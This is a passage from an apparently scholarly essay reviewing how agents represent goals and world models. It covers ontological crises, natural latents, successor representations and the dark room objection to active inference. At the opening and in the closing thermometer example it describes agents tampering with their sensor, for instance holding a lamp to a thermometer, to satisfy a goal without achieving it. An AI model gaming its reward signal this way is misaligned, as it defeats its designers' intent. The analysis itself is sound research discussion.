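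A designer could instead define the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which mean the same under every model. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the room. An agent whose only goal is a certain reading might get it by tampering with the thermometer.

### Carrying a goal over to a better model

De Blanc proposes a repair that translates the new model's states into the old model's. A map assigns each new state a probability distribution over the old states, and the new state's utility is the average of the old utilities under that distribution. To find a good map, he pairs it with a second one from old states to new and looks for the pair that best allows each model to simulate the other. If one translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back, it should be close to the new model's own prediction.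 The two models should also predict the same sensations. De Blanc measures the mismatches by their Kullback-Leibler divergence and searches for the pair with the smallest total.

He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best map from ten runs matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one. It matched the new second square with the old second and the new fourth with the old third, and split the middle square about evenly between those two old squares. The right-hand end therefore kept its utility of 1 and every other square had 0, as most people would expect.

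The method works less well for other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand on the second square, the same map would have given the new middle square a utility of about 0.5. But nothing about the corridor determines whether standing there is half as good as what the agent wanted. The map depends on how the squares behave and look, not on why the agent wanted to reach one of them. It also has to match every new state with some mixture of old ones, so it would produce a utility even for a goal about something that doesn't exist, such as ghosts. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it needs too much computation for large models. It also requires both models in a usable form, with the same sensors and actions.

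Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when a translation is certain to exist between two agents who make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different latent variables. The first agent's variable is guaranteed to be a function of the second's if it satisfies mediation, meaning that the observations are independent of each other given the variable, and redundancy, meaning that each observation alone is enough to determine the variable. Their example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any sizeable portion of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one portion give no further information about another. Any model that explains what the portions have in common must therefore contain enough information to work out the temperature.

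They also prove that no weaker conditions give this guarantee. The second agent can use the state of one portion of gas as its latent variable, so the first agent's variable must be readable from that portion alone.

De Blanc's agent could therefore keep its goal if the goal referred to temperature and its old and new models agreed about the relevant measurements. The goal would still depend on some world model, but not a particular one. A goal about trees may also survive, since examining one tree tells any observer something about others. But agents usually change models because the new one predicts better, and the theorem applies only to observations on which the two models agree. Wentworth and Lorell also note that such variables don't always exist. A stranger's happiness may not qualify, because what looks like a smile can be a grimace, and no single observation settles which it is.

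### Conclusions stored without their premises

A trained agent may not store its goal anywhere, even if the goal has a clear meaning. Most value functions discount later rewards. With a discount of 0.9, each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth. A stored value of 9 is then ambiguous in the same way as the warehouse robot's product of 9. It could come from a certain reward of 10 one step away (0.9 × 10) or from a 50% chance of a reward of 20 one step away (0.9 × 0.5 × 20). If somebody removes the reward, an agent that has kept only the 9 has no record of the reward to change. It has to keep going back and finding no reward until the 9 falls. The overtrained rats that kept pressing for pellets they had come to dislike behaved as if they had stored this kind of result. A policy stores even less, perhaps only the instruction to go left.

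Beren Millidge (2023), in *Orthogonality is expensive*, explains why engineers build such agents anyway. An engineer can replace any part of a fully separated agent like the warehouse robot, but its planner has to search for a plan every time. If it considers four actions at each of ten steps, it has 1,048,576 sequences to compare. Training can do most of this work in advance and store the results in a policy or a value function. The agent then acts quickly, but the stored results may be useless if the reward changes.

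A policy trained only on reward learns the facts that help it earn that reward, but not the other facts it would need for a different goal. To be ready for any goal, an agent would have to learn a lot that doesn't help with its current one. Millidge concludes that full separation is one end of a trade-off between flexibility and efficiency, and that nobody should expect it by default. He presents this as a challenge to the orthogonality thesis, but Bostrom's thesis doesn't require agents to store their goals separately. Millidge also doesn't measure the trade-off, though he says the future of AI depends on how much efficiency an agent must give up to be flexible.

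Joe Carlsmith's *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness* distinguishes two kinds of agent. A clean agent has a "goal slot" and a separate "goal-pursuing engine", so training could change the goal and leave the engine alone. Discussions of AI risk often assume this design. A messy agent's behaviour comes from a tangle of local rules, impulses and habits of attention. An experienced bond trader, for instance, may do better by instinct than by reasoning through every trade, though the same instincts would fail in the cryptocurrency market. An instinct to sell reflects both how bond prices move and what the trader is trying to gain, and it may be impossible to separate the two.

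Carlsmith also imagines two equally able men who apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants to give his wages to animal charities, while Fred enjoys the work. Fred will probably do it better, because horror and pity will distract Bob. Carlsmith takes this to show that Bob's abilities are mixed up with his values. But Bob also has two conflicting goals. An agent whose goals were completely separate from its knowledge would also handle the animals more gently if it had both, so this example is weaker evidence of mixing than the trader.

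Carlsmith places people between the two extremes. A person can grab a biscuit without deciding to, but can also work out how to do an unfamiliar job. Carlsmith expects local rules to be favoured when an agent must act quickly in a narrow range of situations, and explicit reasoning about means and ends when it must cope with many different ones. If he is right, the economic argument supports separation in agents that must take on new tasks, just as it supported maps over memorised routes for the courier with many errands.

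### Storing visits and rewards separately

There are arrangements between a full planner and a bare stored value. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced the successor representation, which stores how often the agent expects to visit each place. A visit one step ahead counts as 0.9, a visit two steps ahead as 0.81, and so on. The value of a starting place *s* is then

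V(*s*) = the sum, over all places *s*′, of M(*s*, *s*′) × R(*s*′)

where M(*s*, *s*′) is the expected discounted number of visits to *s*′ and R(*s*′) is the reward there.

Suppose a robot always goes from the hall to the storeroom and then to the charger, where its run ends. At first, the robot gets a reward of 10 at the charger and none elsewhere. An engineer then sets that reward to 0 and adds a reward of 4 at the storeroom.

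| Starting place | Visits to hall | Visits to storeroom | Visits to charger | Value at first | Value after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 8.1 | 3.6 |
| Storeroom | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 9 | 4 |
| Charger | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |

The storeroom's first value is still 9, but the robot now stores it as 0.9 visits multiplied by a reward of 10. If the robot had reached the charger only half the time and the reward there had been 20, it would have stored the 9 as 0.45 visits multiplied by 20. When the rewards change, the visits stay the same, so the robot can get the new values immediately by multiplying again, as *Reward Bases* (2024) explains. This way, an agent could respond to a new need as quickly as the salt-starved rats did, without searching through plans.

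The separation is still incomplete, because the visits depend on the robot's policy. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (2017) defines them as the visits an agent expects if it follows a particular policy. The robot learned its policy while it wanted to reach the charger. Suppose it never enters a workshop next to the hall. If the engineer puts a reward of 100 in the workshop, the robot multiplies it by zero visits and still values the hall at 3.6, although going straight to the workshop would be worth 90. The stored visits are therefore partly a record of the robot's old goal, even though they look like beliefs about the world.

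An agent that knows how the rooms connect can calculate the visits a new policy would produce without trying it out. *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* (2026) computes these visits from known connections. But such an agent already has a world model in the ordinary sense.

### What agents learn when their goals vary

If stored conclusions lose information because they serve only one goal, an agent trained on many goals should lose less. In a maze, two rooms may be equally far from the exit, so the value of an action for reaching the exit doesn't show which room it leads to. But if the agent has also learned values for reaching a kitchen next to only one of the rooms, the two sets of values together can show where the action leads.

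Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, turned this idea into a method for recovering a world model from an agent's values. In a consistent agent, the value of an action equals the reward the agent expects next plus the discounted value of where it expects to be. Reinforcement learning usually adjusts the values until they fit the world, but their method keeps the values and rewards fixed and adjusts a candidate world model until it fits them. In a grid of four rooms, they recovered a nearly perfect model from an agent trained on one goal when its moves were reliable. They used four goals when wind disturbed the moves, and twenty when the agent could be teleported at random. They also prove that in some unpredictable worlds a single goal is not enough to recover the model, even if one knows the values for every policy and discount.

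They then trained a simulated arm with two joints to move its fingertip to any of four places. Its stored values were inaccurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the recovered world model had an error of only 0.00012. Policies trained entirely inside that model were close to optimal at goals the arm had not been trained on, including reaching a target speed. Across networks of different sizes, agents that did better at their training goals had more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward earned and model error.

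In another test, Letcher and colleagues trained one simulated car to reach certain positions and another to reach certain speeds. The world models extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than either was to the truth. The extraction method may have introduced some of their shared errors, but the result is still good evidence that agents with quite different goals can learn the same facts.

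This partly answers the economic argument, since training on varied goals preserves far more knowledge than a single stored 9 does. But the researchers needed to know the rewards to recover the model. The arm could not pursue a target speed until they had extracted the model from its values for other goals and trained a new policy on it.

Richens and colleagues likewise note that their proof shows that a capable agent's policy contains a world model, but not that the agent uses it for planning. Two papers from 2026 change the conditions of that proof. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that act partly at random and to worlds they can only partly observe. Randomness makes the recovered model less accurate, but an agent cannot avoid learning about its world by acting randomly. Cifuentes also shows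 that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem assumed.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, doubt that any real agent is good at every goal. They prove that any suboptimal agent that chooses actions using only the current state and the goal will fall arbitrarily far short of optimal on some sufficiently long goal. So they estimate the agent's knowledge one transition at a time, using goals whose success depends on that transition alone. If the agent is perfect at such goals with up to nine stages, they can recover the transition's probability from its policy to within 0.05. If its success rate may be up to a tenth below the best possible, the margin for a fifty-fifty transition grows to about 0.094. An agent that shops online may therefore need accurate beliefs about what happens when it logs in, yet be completely wrong about pages it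 never needs. These beliefs are still distinct from its goals, but its goals have determined which of them are accurate.

Goals can also distort a world model that engineers have built as a separate part. In *AnyGoal* (2026), Nam, Mahajan and colleagues tested models trained on recordings of an agent pushing a block to a target position. When the recorded agent was far from the block, it usually moved towards it. A model can fit such recordings by predicting that the agent will approach the block, while ignoring the agent's actions. The researchers then gave a planner the model and a new task, to move around while avoiding the block. The model performed poorly, even though the task needed only familiar movements.

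To look for the cause, Nam and colleagues gave the models different actions in the same situation. In four environments, the predictions changed less in situations where the recorded agents' goals had most constrained their behaviour. A weak response to the action doesn't prove that a prediction is wrong, but it fits the failures on the new task. Interpreting images was part of the problem. When the researchers supplied the exact positions of objects, planning no longer got worse on tasks that involved only free movement. It still got worse on tasks that required contact between objects, where prediction errors often grew ten to a thousand times larger.

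These systems pass the storage test by design, since the goal is an input to the planner and the world model is a separate network. But the network has learned the recorded agent's goal as if it were a law of motion. This is a false belief that recordings with more varied actions could correct. Until then, if an engineer changes the goal from pushing the block to avoiding it, the planner will select actions to stay away from the block, but the world model will keep predicting that the agent will get closer to it.

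## The dark room objection and its replies

If the brain's only task is to reduce surprise, an agent should do best where nothing happens. Someone sitting in a dark, silent room can predict almost every sensation she will have, yet she will be bored within hours and desperate to get out within days. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this puzzle as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. The philosopher Colin Klein writes in *What do predictive coders want?* (2018) that David Mumford had noticed in 1992 that a perfectly predicting brain would be in something like nirvana, but had not meant it as an objection.

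A Humean can easily say that a person leaves the dark room because she wants food, company or something to do. A theorist who has replaced wants with predictions must explain her leaving by predictions alone, so the dark room case tests whether the same predictions can be both forecasts and goals.

Suppose an agent in such a room can stay or leave. If it stays, it will certainly observe darkness. If it leaves, it has a 0.8 chance of finding food and a 0.2 chance of finding nothing. The entropy of its forecast, or the average surprise it expects, is 0 nats if it stays and 0.50 nats if it leaves. An agent that simply chose the more predictable option would stay.

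Predicting hunger gives the agent in the dark room no reason to leave and eat unless it also wants not to be hungry. The psychologists Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, quote Klein's point that hunger in a dark room is easy to predict: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". If we add hunger to what the agent observes when it stays, the entropy of staying is still 0, as long as the hunger grows as predicted.

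Sims (2017), in *The Problems with Prediction*, separates three worries that people call the dark room objection. The first is that agents that minimize prediction error would avoid all stimulation. The second is that prediction alone could not explain play and exploration, even in an agent that did leave the dark room. The third is that a theory flexible enough to allow for all of these behaviors would rule nothing out.

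### Surprising for what kind of creature?

Friston answered in 2013 that a dark room is surprising "because we do not expect to occupy dark rooms". Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, call the problem a misapprehension. The free energy principle concerns how improbable an agent's states are under its own model, whereas critics measure how unpredictable those states are in themselves. The agent's model can include innate expectations, such as not being dehydrated.

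An agent with a preference distribution can score each option by its average surprise under that distribution, where lower is better. If the distribution gives food a probability of 0.9 and the other two outcomes 0.05 each, leaving scores 0.8 × 0.105 + 0.2 × 3.00 = 0.68.

| How the agent scores its options | Staying | Leaving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the entropy of its forecast | 0 | 0.50 | Stay |
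| By preferences with food at 0.9 | 3.00 | 0.68 | Leave |
| By preferences with darkness at 0.9 | 0.11 | 3.00 | Stay |

The forecast is the same in every row, so the preference distribution decides between the last two. (Scoring by the divergence between the two distributions would lower both of those figures for leaving by 0.50 and change neither choice.)

Some agents would stay in the dark room, but this is not a flaw in Friston's reply. Bruineberg and colleagues (2018), in *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, remark that a bat might expect to spend long periods in the dark. Lundh (2026), in *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a review of the textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston, mentions animals that have evolved to live in caves. Bruineberg and his co-authors say that prior preferences solve the dark room problem. Bruineberg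 later co-wrote the paper with Junker that argues such preferences are desires.

Friston calls these preferences expectations, but the ones in the second row cannot be the agent's forecast. Even if the agent were certain to leave, it should expect food with a probability of 0.8, not 0.9. It can have a coherent forecast if it also predicts its own choice. If it is 95% sure that it will leave, it should assign probabilities of 0.76 to food, 0.19 to nothing and 0.05 to darkness. Leaving then has the lower score, 0.55 against 3.00 for staying, so the agent leaves. But if it is 95% sure that it will stay, staying has the lower score, 0.05 against 3.50 for leaving, so it stays. Both forecasts are self-fulfilling, and nothing about the room or the food determines which one the agent has.

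An online essay, *The Way You Go Depends A Good Deal On Where You Want To Get*, defends a similar idea. It argues that an agent picks the action that is least surprising now, whatever sensations will follow, so a stream of random numbers in the room with the food would not deter the agent. This removes the attraction of the dark room. But the essay explains that going to the food is less surprising "because obviously you like food better than darkness". The agent's liking for food explains its prediction, so the essay has not replaced liking with prediction.

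Sun and Firestone worry that predictions about oneself could explain anything. They compare them to the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's appeal to self-reinforcement. Skinner tried to explain all behaviour by reinforcement, roughly the rewards that follow it. Noam Chomsky objected that people talk to themselves when nobody is around and that children imitate the sounds of cars, although nobody rewards them for it. Skinner answered that they reinforce themselves. Chomsky replied that this was either false or so empty that it would fit any behaviour. In the same way, one could say that people dance because they predict they won't stay still, and give to charity because they predict they will do good deeds.

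In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) respond, much as Friston does, that the free energy principle is "a framework, not a testable hypothesis". Sun and Firestone answer that reinforcement was not a testable hypothesis either. Critics could, however, test and reject the claim that reinforcement accounts for everything people do.

The charge of triviality is fair, but it applies to desires too. "She did it because she wanted to" would fit anything she did. Either kind of explanation becomes testable when the modeller specifies the preferences before observing the behaviour. If food is set at 0.9 and each other outcome at 0.05, the agent should leave even when the chance of food is one in a hundred, because finding nothing is no worse for it than darkness. If it stayed, those values would be wrong. The charge is therefore a reason to specify preferences in advance, but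 it doesn't help settle whether preferences are beliefs.

### Optimistic predictions

Van de Cruys and colleagues reply that some predictions are optimistic, and that an animal's body keeps predicting an adequate level of glucose even in a famine. They also cite a reported link between clinical depression, greater realism and weaker motivation, and take this to suggest that action requires some optimism. The link is weak evidence that wanting is a kind of predicting, because someone with ordinary beliefs and desires will also try less hard if she thinks she will probably fail.

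Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), reply by imagining a dark room with a drip that supplies the right nutrients, a thermostat, and whatever else the body needs. All the body's optimistic predictions would come true there, but people would still want to leave.

If the agent also makes optimistic predictions about friends and hikes, it may leave even this room. But Sun and Firestone ask what makes it optimistic to predict a feast. For an ascetic, the optimistic prediction might be a day of solitary meditation. Whether a prediction is optimistic depends on what the person wants, so sorting predictions into optimistic and pessimistic ones already relies on desires.

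A defender could drop the word "optimistic" and just have the modeller give the agent a confident prediction that its body temperature will be 37 degrees. There are biological grounds for that figure that don't depend on what the agent wants, since people die when they are much colder or hotter. There are no such grounds for predicting hikes or the ascetic's solitude, so to decide which of those predictions to include, the modeller would have to find out what each person wants.

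Even the biological reply to the objection covers less than it seems to. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, describes the male funnel-web spider, which spends most of its life in a den and ambushes passing prey. No female will come to him, so he must go out into a much less predictable world to mate. Seth had written in an earlier book that living things must let some things change in order to keep others the same, and that this is why they don't stay in the dark room. But the spider already has everything he needs to stay the same in his den, and he leaves it to reproduce.

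Godfrey-Smith's other example is a coral that releases its eggs and sperm into the sea. If it times the release well, they will meet those of other corals, but the coral never senses whether they did. Good timing therefore can't make its later sensations less surprising. One could say that the population registers the result, because genes for good timing spread. Godfrey-Smith answers that "prediction" is then only a metaphor and no longer constrains what any individual does.

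A model with a preference distribution can account for both animals. If a modeller gives meeting a female a high probability, the spider leaves his den for the same reason the agent with food at 0.9 leaves its room. The coral never observes fertilisation, so the modeller would have to give a high probability to the sensation of releasing gametes at the right cue. But the modeller cannot derive these preferences from the animals' survival. Klein had made the related point that existing is not the same as being well adapted, because evolution also requires reproduction.

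Lundh defends the free energy principle against an earlier version of Godfrey-Smith's argument, mainly by arguing that surprise is always relative to a model and that human models include a preference for light. But he doubts that such preferences are beliefs. He finds it hard to accept that a bacterium has beliefs about how likely things are, and he holds that prescriptions cannot be reduced to descriptions. His defence therefore relies on the distinction between preferences and beliefs that Van de Cruys and his co-authors wanted to remove.

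Optimism also creates a problem for an agent with only one set of predictions. If the agent in the dark really predicts that it has food, it is wrong about where it is. Klein reports the objection that such an agent would have to hallucinate its goal to move towards it. Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, accept a version of this. They studied the dark room problem with a simulated agent, and they trace it mainly to the assumption that agents should have accurate models of the world.

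A bacterium might get by with an inaccurate model, but an agent that has to choose between doors would not. If one door leads to food with a probability of 0.8 and another with a probability of 0.3, an agent that confidently predicts food behind both has no reason to choose the better one. It needs the accurate probabilities as well as the optimistic prediction, in which case the probabilities are its forecast and the optimistic prediction is its goal.

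### Pessimistic predictions

People also make predictions they hope are wrong. In an example from Sun and Firestone, someone going out predicts that she will drink too much, so she brings less cash and asks her friends to keep an eye on her. On the ordinary account, she believes that she will drink too much and wants not to. If predictions drive action, however, her prediction should make her drink more. Her friends now also expect her to drink too much, so they should reduce their own prediction error by buying her more drinks.

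Sun and Firestone consider two replies. The first is that a woman who thinks she will drink too much may not know her own predictions, and may expect deep down to stay sober. The second is that she may really predict that she will either drink too much or find a way to prevent it. They think the first reply makes people implausibly ignorant of themselves, and the second needs to explain which alternative prevails. They add that an investor who expects a crash does not try to cause one.

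Van de Cruys and his co-authors have a partial answer. They hold that predictions engage the body mainly when they are precise and concern its own movements and posture. This works for the case of the investor, whose forecast is about the market, but not for the drinker, who can foresee in some detail that she will lift a fifth glass.

The online essay suggests another restriction, that actions can only fulfil predictions about the future. This is meant to explain why its author, who mistakenly believed there was still food in their mouth, tried to chew it instead of putting more food in to make the belief true. The restriction is sensible, but it doesn't exclude the drinker's case, because the drinker's prediction is about an evening that is still in the future.

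The agent that is 95% sure it will stay in the dark room has the same problem. If that forecast is also its goal, it can't try to make the forecast false. If it has separate preferences that put food at 0.9, it can expect that habit will keep it in the room and still prop the door open tonight to make leaving easier tomorrow.

### Leaving in order to learn

Seth and his colleagues base their reply less on what the agent expects and more on what it could find out. An agent that wants to minimize surprise over the long run should learn how its world works, so it should leave the dark room and accept more surprise for a while. They say the bonus for information in expected free energy follows from the mathematics and is not an ad hoc addition.

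That depends on how one extends free energy to observations the agent has not yet made. Sajid and colleagues (2021), in *Active inference: demystified and compared*, acknowledge that there are several ways to do this. Beren Millidge, one of Seth's co-authors, and others had proposed an alternative that yields agents with no drive to seek information. Sajid and her colleagues keep the standard formula because they want to model curious agents. This is a reasonable choice, but it means that the wish to reduce surprise does not by itself explain why animals are curious.

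A bonus for information can get an agent out of the dark room, though perhaps only once. Suppose the agent mildly prefers darkness, giving it a probability of 0.4 against 0.3 each for food and nothing, and that the 0.8 is its confidence that a tree outside bears fruit all year round. Without the bonus, staying scores 0.92 and leaving scores 1.20, so the agent stays, because it picks the lower score. With the bonus, leaving scores 0.70, because going out would settle whether the tree bears fruit, which is worth 0.50 nats, and so the agent leaves. A second trip would teach it nothing, so leaving scores 1.20 again and the agent returns to the dark room for good.

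Friston and others have said that the first thing anyone would do in a dark room is turn on the lights, because that resolves uncertainty. The same limit applies here, because once the agent has looked round an empty room, it learns nothing more by keeping the light on.

Sajid and colleagues used simulations to show what curiosity does on its own. Their agents moved around a frozen lake of nine squares, starting in one corner. One of two squares held a frisbee and the other held a hole, and an agent that reached either one could not leave. Each agent scored 100 for reaching the frisbee. When the frisbee stayed in one place, agents that preferred it averaged 99.88 over 500 episodes. Agents with no preferences averaged 50.03, because they learned just as much from falling into the hole as from finding the frisbee. Sajid and colleagues expect such an agent to stop behaving purposefully as it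 runs out of things to learn.

Curiosity is the only reply that needs no preference distribution, and these results show that it explains little without one. Sun and Firestone give examples of people who act with almost nothing to learn. Someone rereads a poem she knows by heart. A terminally ill patient finally takes a trip he has always dreamed of, although he has little future left in which better predictions could help him. A modeller can give the poem a high probability in the reader's preference distribution, but then the preference explains the rereading, not the information. Seth and his colleagues answer "In the details, perhaps not" when they ask whether their approach will extend to poetry and rollercoasters.

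Sun and Firestone also ask how long the long run is. An agent that looks ahead one day might stay in the room, while one that looks ahead a lifetime could justify leaving for almost any reason. Unless a model specifies the period in advance, it can fit either choice. Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, adds that needs are often urgent, and that someone facing a lion cannot wait for an answer that is right in the long run. He grants that predictive models of particular abilities, such as the control of movement, succeed, but he objects to a theory of motivation that has "no desires, no drives, no reward signals".

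### Klein's dilemma about revision

In another paper, Klein raised a further problem, which Junker and colleagues describe. Suppose that someone acts on the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water". If she revised it easily in light of evidence, a long spell of thirst without water might lead her to conclude that she is not a person who drinks when thirsty. So the prediction must resist evidence if it is to make her drink. But she ought to stop drinking the water when she learns that it is contaminated, and she can do so only if evidence can change the prediction.

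She could add exceptions, such as "unless the water is contaminated" or "unless I am fasting". Sun and Firestone object that nobody is born knowing about religious fasts, so people would have to learn the exceptions, which is impossible if evidence cannot change the prediction. With enough exceptions, the prediction starts to look like a description of what she does instead of a cause of it. Junker and his co-authors add that even a fairly simple creature would need a practically endless list of exceptions.

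Precision alone doesn't solve the problem. Her confidence in the prediction could fall when she hears about the contamination, but ordinary Bayesian learning would also lower it after a few days without a drink. Something must make her confidence fall in the first case but not in the second. The obvious difference is that contaminated water would harm her, which she doesn't want.

Junker and his co-authors say that a Humean can solve the problem by updating the person's desires, so that she now prefers bottled drinks to tap water. If she wants to be healthy and not thirsty, though, she only has to change her forecast of what tap water will do to her. Likewise, if the agent in the dark room learns that the food outside is poisoned, it can keep its preference for wholesome food and change its forecast of what will happen if it leaves. As with Hume's fruit, only a derived desire has changed.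 The dilemma is serious only if the same prediction has to be both the forecast and the goal.

### Preferences learned from what happens most

Forecasts and preferences can also merge in an agent that starts with both, if it learns them in the same way. In one simple method, the agent keeps a count for each outcome and adds one whenever it observes that outcome. Its preference for an outcome is that outcome's share of the total. Suppose the agent begins with a count of 1 each for food, nothing and darkness, and spends 17 days in the dark room. Its counts are now 1, 1 and 18, so its preferences are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9. These are the same preferences as those of the agent in the table that liked the dark, so this agent will choose to stay.

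A strong initial preference for food does not protect the agent for long. Suppose it starts with counts of 18 for food and 1 for each of the others, and someone locks it in for ten days. Darkness now has a count of 11 out of 30. The agent still ranks food highest, at 0.6, but it might go out and find nothing, so leaving scores 1.09 and staying 1.00. It therefore stays when the door opens.

Sajid and colleagues found this pattern on the frozen lake. They removed the preset preferences and let agents learn what they preferred from counts that started at 1. Some agents fell into the hole early on. They couldn't get out, so they kept observing themselves there and came to prefer it. Others happened to keep finding the frisbee and came to prefer that. When agents also had to learn about the lake, they explored at first, but after five trials they went straight to the hole.

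In the researchers' description, such an agent watches its own behaviour and concludes, "I am the sort of creature that enjoys spending time in holes". They count this as a success, because on their view an active inference agent succeeds if it learns a consistent way of behaving and keeps it up, and an agent that always seeks holes does so. They accept that a designer who wanted the frisbee would be unhappy with it. But "enjoys" is an odd word for the agent's behaviour, since it was in the hole only because it had fallen in.

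A second paper on such learning, *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (Sajid, Tigas and Zakharov, 2021), supports the same conclusion. Its agents developed confident preferences in a constant environment and acted to satisfy them, but in a changeable environment they stayed unsure of their preferences and kept exploring. The first result bears on the dark room, which is about as constant as an environment can be.

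Familiarity does sometimes breed liking, so the method may capture part of how people acquire tastes, but it can't explain all of it. Junker and his co-authors point out that someone can learn from one bite that she dislikes a food, and that nobody has to learn to dislike pain. If preferences and forecasts follow the same rule, they converge, as they did for the visitor who kept ordering spaghetti. If preferences follow a different rule, the agent has a way of learning what is good that isn't just a way of learning what is likely.

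The agents on the frozen lake kept their preferences in a separate table, so storing preferences separately is not enough to answer the dark room objection. To reliably leave the room for food, an agent also needs preferences that a long stay in the dark does not change.

Most modellers ensure this by fixing the preference distribution themselves. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, say that active inference agents in general cannot learn what they should do, and that researchers have paid hardly any attention to how to specify their preferences. Torresan and colleagues had agents cross a grid of nine squares to the opposite corner. Some agents had preferences that put nearly all the probability on a separate target square for each step. From the eighth episode onwards, all ten of these agents reached the corner every time. Agents with only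 the final target made more mistakes, but they eventually found all six shortest routes and learned more about where each move would take them. None of the agents could change its preferences, but those preferences affected how much it learned about the grid.

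## Specifying values and modelling rewards when preferences are priors

In active inference, a designer specifies what an agent wants by choosing its preference distribution. Torresan and colleagues say this is effectively the same as designing a reward function in reinforcement learning. Writing preferences as probabilities does no harm by itself. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) makes the preference for each observation proportional to the exponential of its reward, as Wentworth did with utilities, so taking logarithms gives the reward back. Any harm must come from how the agent uses the distribution or how someone chose its probabilities.

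### The bonus for information

Wei treats expected free energy as a reward at each step, equal to the designer's reward plus a bonus for information. Wei asks how much of the designer's reward an agent loses by maximising this sum.

The standard of comparison is the Bayes-optimal policy, which earns as much reward as anyone could with the same knowledge. It accounts for what the agent will learn along the way and how its plans will change in response. The usual active inference planner scores a fixed sequence of actions, as if no observation could change it. In the T-maze, suppose the cheese is worth 1 and the shock −1. A planner that must commit to an arm in advance values "visit the cue, then enter an arm" at 0, while the Bayes-optimal planner values it at 1 because it will enter whichever arm the cue indicates. The difference is the value of the information, and the bonus in expected free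 energy substitutes for it. For a cue that settles a fifty-fifty question, the bonus is ln 2, or about 0.69.

The bonus measures how much the agent learns, not how useful the information is. The cue is worth 10 if the cheese is worth 10 and the shock −10, and 0.1 if they are worth 0.1 and −0.1, but its bonus is 0.69 in both cases. A sign that told the agent which of two colours the ceiling was would also get a bonus of 0.69.

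An agent's regret is the total reward it can expect to lose by not following the Bayes-optimal policy. Wei proves an upper limit on the regret of a planner with no bonus:

ε / (1 − γ) + (C + 1) γRI / (1 − γ)²

The limit for a planner with the bonus is lower by (C + 1) I / (1 − γ). Here γ is the discount factor, R is the size of the largest reward, and I is the average information the Bayes-optimal policy gains per step. The number ε measures how bad the optimal policy's actions are according to the planner's own values, and C limits how much more often the planner can reach a situation than the optimal policy does.

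This result modestly favours expected free energy. Wei assumes that every action yields at least 2 nats of information, so R must be at least 2. With a discount of 0.9, the bonus then removes at most an eighteenth of the second term. A lower limit on regret also doesn't prove lower regret. Wei also has to assume that the designer has made the preferences strong enough for reward to outweigh information, and warns that the agent may otherwise be "distracted" from its task.

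Wei's remedy is to multiply every reward by a number λ before converting it into a probability, which divides the relative weight of the bonus by λ. This would only change the scale for an agent that maximises expected utility, but it can reverse a choice made by one that minimises expected free energy. Suppose a delivery robot's preferences are 0.6 for a parcel that arrives on time, 0.3 for a late one and 0.1 for a broken one. A careful route always gets the parcel there on time. On a careless route, 60% of parcels arrive on time, 30% arrive late and 10% break. The robot sees what happens to each parcel, so there is no ambiguity and its score is the divergence of its forecast from its preferences.

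| Preferences (on time, late, broken) | Careful route | Careless route | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.51 | 0 | Careless |
| The same with λ = 5: 0.970, 0.030, 0.0001 | 0.03 | 1.07 | Careful |

With the first set of preferences, the robot breaks one parcel in ten because that matches its preference distribution exactly. The designer meant only that a broken parcel was the worst result. The formula treats the careless route as informative because the robot doesn't know what will happen to each parcel until it sees the result, even though that result teaches it nothing that would help with the next one. So the designer has to get the scale of the utilities right as well as their order.

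In 2021, Friston and others introduced a "sophisticated" planner that does take into account what it will learn. Wei points out that such a planner would be exactly Bayes-optimal without the bonus. The bonus is no longer needed to make up for a failure to anticipate learning, and a designer who keeps it must again choose preferences strong enough to outweigh it.

### Choosing the numbers

Active inference models often define preferences over observations, which rewards a preferred observation whatever its cause. Suppose an agent's preferences assign a probability of 0.8 to its thermometer reading "warm". The thermometer reads "warm" 60% of the time in a warm room and 40% in a cold one. Heating the room has an expected free energy of 0.78. Holding a lamp to the thermometer, so that it always reads "warm", has a lower expected free energy of 0.22, so the agent will use the lamp.

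An ordinary reward for "warm" readings would have the same fault, so writing goals as probabilities isn't the cause. The designer could instead define the preferences over the state of the room. An agent that knows it is holding a lamp to the thermometer also knows that the room is still cold. But the designer then has to identify that state in the agent's model. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* notes that this is difficult when a neural network learns its own code for states, since the code may be impossible to interpret.

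A designer who wants both kinds of preference can run into a contradiction. With this thermometer, no mixture of warm and cold rooms would produce "warm" readings 80% of the time, because solving for the mixture gives the warm room a probability of 2 and the cold room a probability of −1. Only a preferred probability between 0.4 and 0.6 for a "warm" reading corresponds to a preference about the room. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* finds that agents with either kind of preference alone work well enough. Problems arise when someone uses both in one agent, or assumes that results for one kind apply to the other.

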